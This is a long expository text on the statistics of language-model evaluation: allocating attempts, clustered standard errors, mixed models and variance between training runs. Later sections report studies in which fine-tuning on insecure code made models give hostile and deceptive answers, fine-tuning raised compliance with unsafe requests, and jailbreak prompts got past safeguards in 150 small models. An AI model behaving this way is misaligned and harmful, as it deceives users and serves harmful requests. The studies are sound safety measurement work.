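Once every item in a fixed benchmark has had an attempt, the evaluator can divide the remaining attempts unequally. If a model solves an item with probability *p*, the attempt variance for that item is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an item it solves half the time but only about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 attempts lowers the item's contribution to the variance by *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The best plan is to give each further attempt to the item with the largest reduction, which makes the number of attempts per item roughly proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), a rule survey statisticians call *Neyman allocation*.

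Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 items and a 99% chance of solving each of the other 50. With 800 attempts split evenly, eight per item, the standard error is 1.27 points. Using 13 attempts on each uncertain item and three on each easy one lowers it to 1.06 points, which reduces the variance by 31%.

The evaluator doesn't know the probabilities in advance, and a small pilot can give misleading estimates of them. If the model solves an item half the time, four pilot attempts will all give the same result one time in eight. About six of the 50 uncertain items would therefore look perfectly predictable, and the rule, applied as is, would give them hardly any further attempts.

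Adding the pilot attempts to the later ones in a simple average also biases the result. Suppose the model solves an item 80% of the time, and the evaluator makes twelve more attempts only if the four pilot attempts disagree. If all four succeed, the estimate stays at 100%, while a mixed result is averaged with twelve new attempts, which tends to bring it closer to 80%. On average, the estimate for this item is 86%.

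*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids both problems. After a short pilot, it pools information across items, so an item with four successes in four attempts still counts as somewhat uncertain and gets at least one more attempt. It averages the pilot and later attempts separately, then combines the two averages with a weight fixed in advance, which removes the bias.

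To test the method, they generated 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems with each of six language models and simulated smaller evaluations from the resulting success rates. Compared with dividing the budget equally, the method lowered the variance by an average of 12.8% with a budget of eight attempts per item and 33.6% with 64. Matching those reductions with equal division would take about 15% and 51% more attempts. Knowing every success probability exactly would have lowered the variance by about 60%. In one of the 107 combinations of model and benchmark, the method did worse than equal division, by at most 2.4%.

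These gains apply to benchmark accuracy. For one model on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, 32 attempts at each question gave a 95% interval of about ±1.85 points, but only for accuracy on that year's 30 questions. If the item variance were 0.15, the interval for accuracy on similar questions would be about ±14 points, and more attempts at the same 30 questions could not make it much narrower.

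### Items from the same source

New items add less information when they resemble old ones. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance and, for every pair of questions in the same group, adds the product of their scores' differences from the average. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error rises.

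Miller compared the two standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the one that assumes independent questions. On MGSM, which asks 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 for the other. The 2,500 MGSM questions therefore gave about as precise an estimate of generalised accuracy as 700 independent questions would.

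The general rule is the *design effect*, which comes from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + (items per source − 1) × intraclass correlation

This correction is the same as the earlier one for repeated attempts at one question, except that the source replaces the question. For MGSM, the ratio of the two standard errors implies a design effect of about 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

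Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school mathematics templates into many variants. In every design, a small mathematics model answered 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty levels, and only the number of templates changed. The table shows how much the score varied over 1,000 random selections of problems, and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool.

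| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula assumes 100 independent problems. With ten templates, the interval looked normal but missed the true score about half the time.

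The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so extra variants of the same template added little information. If the templates are treated as a sample from an unlimited supply, the design effect with ten variants each is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

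Qiu also tested whether a pilot on 15 other questions could predict the loss of precision. The design effect predicted that the 10 × 10 design would vary 2.77 times as much as the 100 × 1 design, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100 × 1 design used a large share of the available templates, so its selections overlapped heavily and its score varied less than the formula assumes. When Qiu corrected for this overlap, the prediction rose to 3.49.

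A pilot also helps adjust the interval afterwards. Qiu's correction, which widens the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 when there were few sources. It was less reliable for the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates was only 0.76. Resampling whole sources from the evaluated set works poorly when there are few of them, for the same reason that bootstrapping three training runs does. If all the items come from one source, every resample contains only that source.

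The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 Python projects. Using public results from 129 AI systems, Qiu found a median intraclass correlation of 0.034 between tasks from the same project. The score on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points when the 40 tasks came from only two projects. The two-project sample was therefore about as precise as 26 random tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight projects was slightly more precise than choosing 40 at random, because it covered most of the projects that had enough tasks.

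A small correlation can matter when each source supplies many items. With an average of about 42 tasks per project, a correlation of 0.034 gives a design effect of about 2.4. For a claim about Python projects in general, the full set of 500 tasks would be equivalent to at most about 210 independent tasks, and fewer in practice because some projects supply far more tasks than others.

High correlation within groups does not always require new sources. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty. When all the problems came from a random 12 of the 35 groups, the score varied almost three times as much, and the design effect predicted this increase fairly well. But the problems in a group shared only a subject and a difficulty level, and keeping the mix of groups fixed was enough to restore the usual interval's coverage.

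### Variation between training runs

These savings apply only to measuring one trained model, because new items do not reduce the variance between training runs. In the earlier example, the standard deviation between trained models was 2 points. A researcher who trains one model and tests it once on 500 items would then estimate the method's average with a standard error of 3.0 points. Testing on 5,000 items would lower this to 2.1 points, and no number of items could lower it below 2.0.

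Birattari's result does not carry over directly to training methods. A search algorithm makes all its random choices anew in every run, so running it on a new instance also samples that randomness again. A trained model answers every question with the same weights, which result from one random start and one data order. To get an independent run for each question, a researcher would have to train a new model every time.

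A larger test is still worth running until its share of the variance is small. With a 2-point standard deviation between training runs, a test of 625 items contributes as much variance as a single training run. A test of 5,000 items contributes only a ninth of the total. After that, another training run is the only way to make the estimate much more precise.

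## Fit one statistical model to all the runs

A typical batch of experiments has several configurations, a few training runs of each, and one set of items that they all share. Comparing averages requires a separate correction in each comparison for whatever its observations have in common. A *mixed model*, also called a multilevel model, instead uses one equation for the whole batch, with a term for each source of variation, and all the terms are estimated together.

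The main advantage of a joint model is that every run helps to measure the noise. Suppose there are ten configurations with three training runs each. If each configuration is analysed separately, the 95% interval for its true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. If all ten configurations vary equally from run to run, a joint analysis has 20 degrees of freedom for that estimate instead of 2, and the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 1.44 times. The 95% interval for the difference between two configurations then extends 1.7 standard deviations either way instead of 2.3. The drawback is the assumption of equal variation, which Welch's test was designed to avoid.

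### The equation

For answers scored right or wrong, the usual choice is a logistic mixed model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_c + u_i + v_r

Here *p* is the probability that training run *r* of configuration *c* solves item *i*. The left side is the *log-odds*, which is 0 when *p* is 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.2 at 90%. The model adds effects to the log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, because adding them directly to a probability could push it above 1.

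- β_c is the *fixed effect* of the configuration, one number for each. The difference between two of these numbers is what the experiment is meant to find.
- u_i is the *random effect* of the item, or how much easier it is than average for every run. These values come from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose standard deviation the analysis estimates.
- v_r is the random effect of the training run, which has a standard deviation of its own.

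If a configuration has β = 0.85, then a run that is 0.3 worse than average, attempting an item that is 1 easier than average, has log-odds of success of 0.85 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.55, or a success rate of 82%. The model needs no separate term for attempt noise, because it already treats each attempt as a random outcome with probability *p* of success.

Converting β back into a percentage gives the success rate on an item of average difficulty, which can differ from the average score across all items. If item difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a configuration with β = 0.85 would solve an average item 70% of the time but score only about 63% overall. The score is lower because, when the success rate on an average item is above 50%, a harder item lowers the score by more than an item easier by the same amount raises it.

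When runs make several attempts at each item, the equation also needs a run-by-item term, which is easy to leave out. Suppose two trained models each make five attempts at each of the same items, with a run-by-item variance of 0.05 and an attempt variance of 0.10. Without the term, the estimated standard error for their difference would be about 40% too small.

The researcher must also decide which effects are random. A random effect treats the tested values as a sample from a larger population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats items, prompt wordings and repeated calls as random, and the temperature and the choice of language model as fixed. Adding items or wordings averages out the random effects, but the researcher has to try other temperatures or models to learn how much the fixed choices matter. In Kishore's simulated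 grading study, a design with four prompts and three grading models had a reliability of 0.93 if the three models were treated as a sample of capable language models in general, and 0.98 if the conclusions applied only to those three.

### Partial pooling

A mixed model estimates each item, run or subject area partly from its own results and partly from everyone else's. For ordinary averages, the rule is

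estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups / n)

where *n* is the number of observations in the group. The weights follow from how wrong each ingredient is likely to be. A group's own average has an error variance of (variance within groups)/n. The overall average, used as a guess about that one group, has an error variance equal to the variance between groups. Weighting each in inverse proportion to its error variance gives the formula.

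With the item variance of 0.15 and attempt variance of 0.10 from earlier examples, one attempt per item gives w = 0.6. If a language model gets half the items right overall, an item it solves on its only attempt has an estimated success rate of 80%, not 100%. With five attempts per item, w rises to 0.88, and an item solved all five times has an estimated rate of 94%. The logistic version makes the same kind of adjustment on the log-odds scale, but its formula is less simple.

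*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses partial pooling to decide when an evaluation has enough data. The software, from the UK AI Security Institute, stops sampling when the interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width or has stopped shrinking. In nine test settings with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, it cut 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. But ten attempts per item was a generous plan. With the variances above, making one attempt at each of 200 items would cut 90% of the attempts and raise the standard error only from 2.8 to 3.5 points.

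### NIST's comparison on 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared logistic mixed models with the usual average pooled over all questions and with an average that uses repeated attempts at each question.

All three methods gave similar scores for accuracy on similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model had the narrowest, with the average over repeated attempts in between. The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions, and Keller and colleagues claim this advantage only when the model is well specified.

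The fitted item effects are also useful for comparing how hard the questions are. Chemistry questions were harder for these language models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict which questions were hard for the models.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the same UK institute, fits multilevel models with Bayesian methods. The analyst states a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, then updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

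Their first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated scores of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The usual 95% intervals for the same scores are almost the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars are much narrower, but the bars they compare with their 95% intervals show only one standard error. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two areas, while an average over all the questions is about 78% because most of them are reasoning questions. Averaging the two area scores would also give the midpoint.

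The low-data example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The researchers ran o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort and two other models without extra reasoning, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks the agents either always passed or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits these results badly, so the researchers also tried a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. The beta-binomial model scored better on WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. In its estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

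Although each task has few observations, the whole dataset has 11,650. The example therefore supports the beta-binomial model for agents' results, but it is weak evidence that the method is reliable with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation.

The framework counts two models as equivalent when one credible interval lies entirely inside the other, which is unsafe with so few questions. If each of two models solves three of five questions, a uniform prior gives both an interval of 22% to 88%, yet their true scores could be 40 points apart. A claim of equivalence needs an interval for the difference in scores that fits inside a margin fixed beforehand.

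### Hyperparameters and data properties as sources of variance

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) adds terms to the model for the training method's settings and for features of the test data. *DECoVaC* (2019) had already proposed a mixed model with nested effects for hyperparameters, seeds and reruns.

The example compares a new method for training a language model called BART to summarise news articles with ordinary training. The score is Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The best version of the new method scored 44.72, against 44.15 for the best baseline. But the new method's average across all 30 versions, which covered three values of a setting called λ, two types of noise and five seeds, was 41.06, well below the baseline's 44.15.

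To find the cause, they split the variance of the new method's scores among random effects:

| Source | Share of variance in Rouge-1 |
|---|---|
| Differences between articles | 55.8% |
| λ | 15.0% |
| Seed | 0.7% |
| Type of noise | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 27.1% |

Five seeds at one good value of λ would have made the method look very stable.

Data properties enter as fixed effects, with an interaction term:

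score = β + β_d × d + (β_c + β_cd × d) × new + b_s + error

Here *d* might be how easy an article is to read, *new* is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, and b_s is the random effect of the article. The coefficient β_cd measures how the new method's advantage changes as articles get easier to read. On Rouge-2, which counts shared word pairs, the best version improved mostly on readable articles with common words. These articles made up less than a quarter of the data.

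The reversal of the ranking is less certain than its p-value (below 0.0001) suggests, because the test has a random effect for articles but none for λ. λ contributes a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an average over three values of λ has a standard error of about 2.9 points, nearly as large as the 3.1-point gap. The three values are also not a random sample, because the method's inventors chose them as candidates for tuning. The result shows that the method depends heavily on λ, but someone who tunes λ well could still prefer the method.

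### When the assumptions are wrong

A mixed model makes assumptions that an average does not, and these can be wrong. Item difficulties may not follow a normal distribution, the model may lack a needed term, or success rates may cluster at 0 and 1, as on GAIA. Researchers can test stated assumptions, as the WAIC comparison did, but such a test only ranks the models they fit.

Another reply is to use a statistical model without making the validity of the results depend on it. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) fits one to earlier language models' answers and uses it to choose the questions expected to be most informative about a new language model. A poor statistical model wastes attempts, but the confidence intervals keep their stated coverage even if that model is wrong.

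The alternatives to a mixed model also fail on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with several questions per task. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model with a term for tasks had the right coverage at every size. The simulation favoured that model because the data came from the same equations and priors that it used. In further simulations where the priors did not match, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

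### Two or three training runs

The most relevant objection for training experiments is that estimating a random effect for runs requires enough runs. With two runs, the true standard deviation between runs could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times its estimate.

Standard software can also estimate the run variance as exactly zero when the runs' scores differ by less than attempt noise alone would predict. In the earlier example with 500 items, where the true standard deviation between runs was 2 points, this would happen in about 28% of fits to three runs of one configuration and about 44% of fits to two runs. The analysis would then treat answers as independent of the run that produced them, which is the pseudoreplication the model was meant to prevent.

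A Bayesian prior can rule out zero, but with so few runs it largely determines the answer. Even a prior that looks harmless can have a strong effect. In the first HiBayES example, the prior for the standard deviation between subject areas puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although coding and reasoning differed by 1.8. That example had thousands of questions, enough to outweigh the prior. With 20 coding questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, the model would pull the coding estimate about five-sixths of the way to the shared average.

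Luettgau and colleagues answer that others can criticize a prior once it is stated, and they recommend checking what results it implies before using it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use a set of priors and report the range of estimates. They also tested HiBayES on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 results, it estimated 57.5%, compared with 57.8% for a method without pooling. With ten times as many results, the two estimates were almost identical. The researchers conclude that pooling can add bias when data are scarce. This is true in principle, but the 0.3-point gap is weak evidence for it because the estimates have intervals more than 5 points wide.

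For training runs, the better remedy is usually to estimate one run variance from all the configurations, as in the batch of ten. With only two configurations of three runs each, there is little to pool, and a t-test on the six run averages better reflects the uncertainty.

### When averages and models agree

The two approaches agree most closely when every run answers every item equally often, there is plenty of data, and the question is about the overall average. In a balanced design, Kishore got the same variance estimates from a mixed model and from classical formulas, to three decimal places. The average still needs the right standard error, which should be based on runs if the claim is about a training method.

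Standard and Bayesian fitting can agree even on small data sets if the priors are weak. In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) gave three language models 25 programming questions, three times each. Claude 4 Sonnet's advantage over GPT-4.1 was 0.548 on the log-odds scale by standard fitting and 0.552 by Bayesian fitting. The Bayesian fit gave a 92.3% probability that Claude was better. This is easier to understand than a p-value of 0.156 but contains nearly the same information, since 1 − 0.156/2 = 0.922. The paper's statistical model has a random effect only for the question, so it treats a language model's three answers to the same question as more independent than they probably are.

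Averages are misleading when data are missing unevenly. Suppose two equally good configurations solve 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. One finishes 50 of each and scores 60%. The other crashes after 50 easy items and 10 hard ones and scores 80% of those. A mixed model compares them on the items both attempted and estimates no difference. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of document-search systems, used mixed models partly because its data sets had very different numbers of queries. The correction fails if results are missing because of how the attempt was going, for example if a program drops attempts that time out, most of which would have failed.

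A Bayesian mixed model is harder to check than an average because readers must inspect the priors, the code and the diagnostics that show whether the fitting procedure converged. A paper can address this by reporting each run's score and the simple averages beside the model's estimates. If the averages and estimates differ noticeably, the author should be able to trace the difference to missing data, pooling or the prior.

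## Whether the claim concerns one trained model or a training method

The five views disagree partly because they concern different claims. "This model refuses 90% of harmful requests" is a claim about one set of weights, and thousands of attempts by that model can support it. If the claim is instead "This training method makes models refuse harmful requests", it covers every model the method could produce, and testing one of them gives a sample of one.

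Safety researchers make both kinds of claim, often from the same data, and the kind of claim determines what they have to repeat. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, and *fine-tuning* is shorter further training of an existing model.

| Claim | What has to be repeated |
|---|---|
| This model fails on 5% of requests like these | Attempts, on many different requests |
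| Fine-tuning this model on insecure code makes it hostile | The fine-tuning |
| This pretraining data gives safer models | Pretraining and everything after it |
| Larger models are more easily corrupted | The experiment, on other models of different sizes |

### How pooled attempts produce tiny p-values

Three models that Deshmukh and colleagues trained by one method scored 74.9, 68.8 and 31.1 percent on 500 problems. If the best and worst models had come from two different methods, an ordinary test on their 1,000 answers would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, and a paper could present this as overwhelming evidence for one method over the other. Even the two closest models would give p = 0.03.

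The p-value is valid for testing whether these two models differ. It doesn't test whether the training methods differ, because the observed gap combines the true gap between the methods with random variation from each training run. More attempts on the same two models measure this combined gap more precisely but can't separate the two sources.

Suppose two methods are identical, and the models they produce vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in earlier examples. One model from each method answers its own random sample of questions and gets about half of them right.

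| Answers per model | Standard error of the difference, from answers alone | Chance of p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | 14% |
| 5,000 | 1.0 points | 51% |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points | 83% |

A sound test would give 5% in every row. This is pseudoreplication again, and no correction can remove it when each method has only one trained model.

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid the confusion by stating whether each standard error covers fresh answers from one trained model or three training runs.

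A paper can contain better evidence about a training method than its p-value. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a language model to score well on an automatic measure of teaching quality. Educators rated lesson plans for 30 cases before and after fine-tuning, and the average fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5 (p < 0.00001). All the plans rated after fine-tuning came from one model, so the p-value supports a claim about that model's plans, not about the training method. But the researchers had trained four models on the same targets, varying only the number of trainable weights, and all four repeated a single teaching choice through all five activities of every lesson. They also showed that the training target rewards this repetition, because the measure scores each activity separately and repeating the best choice gives the highest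 score. The repetition across all four models, together with this explanation, is good evidence about the method.

### Two seeds of emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave hostile and deceptive answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how often this happens in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

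Researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model graded every completion from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted human values. The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The researchers did this with two seeds and tested each seed's completions separately. Two models showed a significant effect on both seeds, and three showed one on only one seed.

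| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The paper's text reports six models that never showed the effect, but its main table has seven. The extra one is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed.

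Schreiber and Goldstein call the last three models in the table inconsistent, but the p-values don't show that these models' behaviour depends on the seed. Testing whether two seeds differ requires comparing their effects directly. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the effects are 0.95 points apart. Their p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89, so the difference has a standard error of √(1.06² + 0.89²) = 1.38, and its p-value is about 0.5. For Llama-3.1-70B, where one seed's p-value was a thousandth above the threshold, the p-value for the difference is about 0.14 if both effects are equally precise. The largest difference between seeds in the whole study, 1.36 points, is for DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent.

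Weak tests of a real effect will often disagree. If each of two seeds has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, both detect it a quarter of the time and exactly one detects it half the time. Some of these tests were weaker than expected from 720 completions per copy. On a 0-to-10 scale, the difference between two averages of 720 completions can't have a standard error above 0.26. A standard error of 1.06 implies at most about 45 usable completions per copy. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded responses marked as code, which may explain why so few were usable.

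A better analysis treats each seed's effect as one observation and pools the noise across models. Eleven models have two seeds, and the gaps between them give a standard deviation of about 0.53 points for a single seed's effect. A two-seed average then has a standard error of 0.38 and must exceed 0.83 to be significant. The two consistent models pass, as do DeepSeek-V3.1-Base at 1.8 and Llama-3.1-70B at 1.5. The calculation assumes that all the models vary equally between seeds, which is doubtful. GPT-OSS-20B also passes, but in the opposite direction, which would mean that insecure code made it better behaved. Its two effects were among the least precise. Still, four susceptible models out of twelve looks like a fairer count than two.

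The paper concludes that consistent misalignment occurs only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The recount affects this conclusion because Llama-3.1-70B has 70 billion. The broader claim that the effect grows with model size has a sounder basis because it treats each model as one observation. The correlation across 13 models is 0.67 (p = 0.012), although Schreiber and Goldstein warn that two models with strong effects could be responsible for it.

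The paper also has a p-value that doesn't account for variation between fine-tuning runs. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, reduced the effect from 2.38 points to 0.56, and a test on the completions gave p < 10⁻¹⁵. If GPT-4o's effect varies between fine-tuning runs as much as the open models' effects did, one run at each learning rate would give p of about 0.03. The lower rate probably helps, but the evidence is far weaker than the first p-value suggests. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice gave a much clearer result, with significant misalignment in all 12 models tested.

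### Separating differences between models from differences between retests

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training text is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. They also ran the test five times on some models to measure how much the share varied without retraining.

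In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave shares from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Sampling new answers from one model to 440 requests would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points. The typical standard deviation across seeds must be smaller than 4 points, since this was the widest range among many.

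Fine-tuning raised the share substantially for every combination of model and data, so the main claim about the method is well supported. The effect of temperature is uncertain. The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion.

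Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, set out to separate the two sources of variation on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of control model on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, with several seeds, and tested each trained model on the same ten arrangements of the balls. In twelve cases, Cowling tested the same trained model twice. The two scores differed by 2 successes on average, and 40 of the 120 individual outcomes changed. If every attempt had been an independent draw at the model's average success rate, about 44 would have changed.

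Retest noise on this scale is a baseline for judging differences between models. Four SmolVLA models, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. At their overall success rate of 52.5%, chance alone would give the counts a variance of 10 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 2.5. The actual variance was 8.25, or 3.3 times as much (p = 0.02), so these models probably did differ. This was the clearest case among five training-set sizes. Over all five, the ratio was 1.6 (p = 0.06).

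The recordings also showed that the four models, trained with different seeds, differed in how often the arm started moving. With 200 demonstrations, it failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of each model's ten attempts. Once it started, the models succeeded about equally often.

Without retests, Cowling could have misread the results for another type, Diffusion Policy. Models trained with different seeds varied three times as much as expected by chance, but repeated tests of the same trained model varied 2.2 times as much as expected. One model succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and, six days later, in only 2. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore have come from changes in the test.

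For the other two types, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.3, both compatible with no difference between seeds. This is weak evidence of stability because, as Cowling notes, four seeds with ten attempts each can reveal only differences about as large as 3 successes versus 9.

### Repeating pretraining

Fraser and colleagues and Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the fine-tuning, which leaves out any variation that comes from pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, included that variation by using a public collection of one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 different data recipes (choices of source, filtering and mixing) with three seeds each. They gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 prompts written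 to get past its safeguards, 20 times per prompt, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

Differences between data recipes accounted for 49% of the variance between models in how often their safeguards failed (95% interval 12% to 70%). Differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32% (16% to 59%), and differences between safety-training seeds for 19% (11% to 37%). With only 25 recipes, the intervals are wide, and it is unclear which source contributes most. On the central estimates, about half the variance was between models trained on the same data in the same way.

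A single model's failure rate was typically 3.44 points away from its recipe's average, while the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the ranking from all six models per recipe in 23.4% of cases.

This is close to what theory predicts. If both kinds of variation are normal, the chance that noise reverses the order of two recipes is

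arctan(error of one recipe's estimate / standard deviation between recipes) / π

which gives 25% for 3.44 and 3.5. With three models per recipe, each from its own pretraining run, the error falls to 1.99 points and the chance to 16%. Getting it down to 5% would take about 40 models per recipe.

Pooling the answers would hide the variation between training runs. Each model gave about 64,000 answers, so an ordinary test would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.3 points. It would then find a significant difference in about 91% of pairs trained with the same recipe but different pretraining seeds. Repeating only the safety training would also understate the variation, giving a standard deviation of about 2.1 points instead of 3.4.

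Chang and colleagues also looked at which prompts each model failed on. For every pair of models, they correlated the failure rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from sampling 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| The data recipe and the pretraining seed, in separate runs (one recipe only) | 0.844 | 0.835–0.853 |
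| The data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

The data recipe therefore strongly affected how often safeguards failed but had very little effect on which prompts got past them. Which prompts succeeded depended mostly on the individual pretraining run, and the same ordering held in all 25 recipes. A prompt that got past one model's safeguards at least nine times in ten did the same to 75% of models from the same pretraining run, but to only 61% of models from another run on the same data.

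The second row of the table comes from repeating one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Rounding differences between GPU calculations changed some weights after the first training step. By the end of the first rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed were. The image generators that Dufour and colleagues retrained with fixed seeds stayed much closer together, so how far rounding errors spread evidently depends on the training. In this case, a laboratory that lost the weights could not get the same model back by rerunning the code with the same seed.

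All these models are small and come from one family. The judging model also missed many refusals. It counted 53% of answers as failures, and an audit reduced the figure to 28%. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand, and models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more closely than models from different runs.

### When only one model exists

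The practical objection is that frontier training takes too much compute to repeat. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for one pretraining run of a one-billion-parameter model, compared with 30 for the safety training. They cite another group's seven-billion-parameter runs, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on an older type of GPU. The largest commercial models are much bigger than either.

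There is also an objection in principle to counting variation between training runs when deciding whether to release a model. People will use one particular set of weights, so variation among models the company might have trained instead is irrelevant. If a lucky seed made this model safer than those the method usually produces, its users still get the safer model. The evaluator should spend the budget on more prompts and more attempts, and leave the variance between training runs out of the standard error.

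The findings of Chang and colleagues strengthen this argument and suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own search for weaknesses. Tests on a sister model are a poor substitute for tests on the model that will be released. Even another round of the same safety training changed a quarter of the most reliable failures.

But the same tests can't show that the training method made the model safe, or that the next model trained that way will be safe. A company that tests one model and then uses its training method for a larger one is relying on a claim about the method. The released model's good results are only one observation supporting that claim, just as one score from a Greek training run was.

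Some studies of training methods also have to rely on single runs. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a proposal to train models, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about desired behaviour. Their largest models had 110 billion parameters, and most conditions had one seed because further runs would have taken too much time and compute. They repeated the last fine-tuning stage on a smaller model, but most of their results come from testing one trained model many times.

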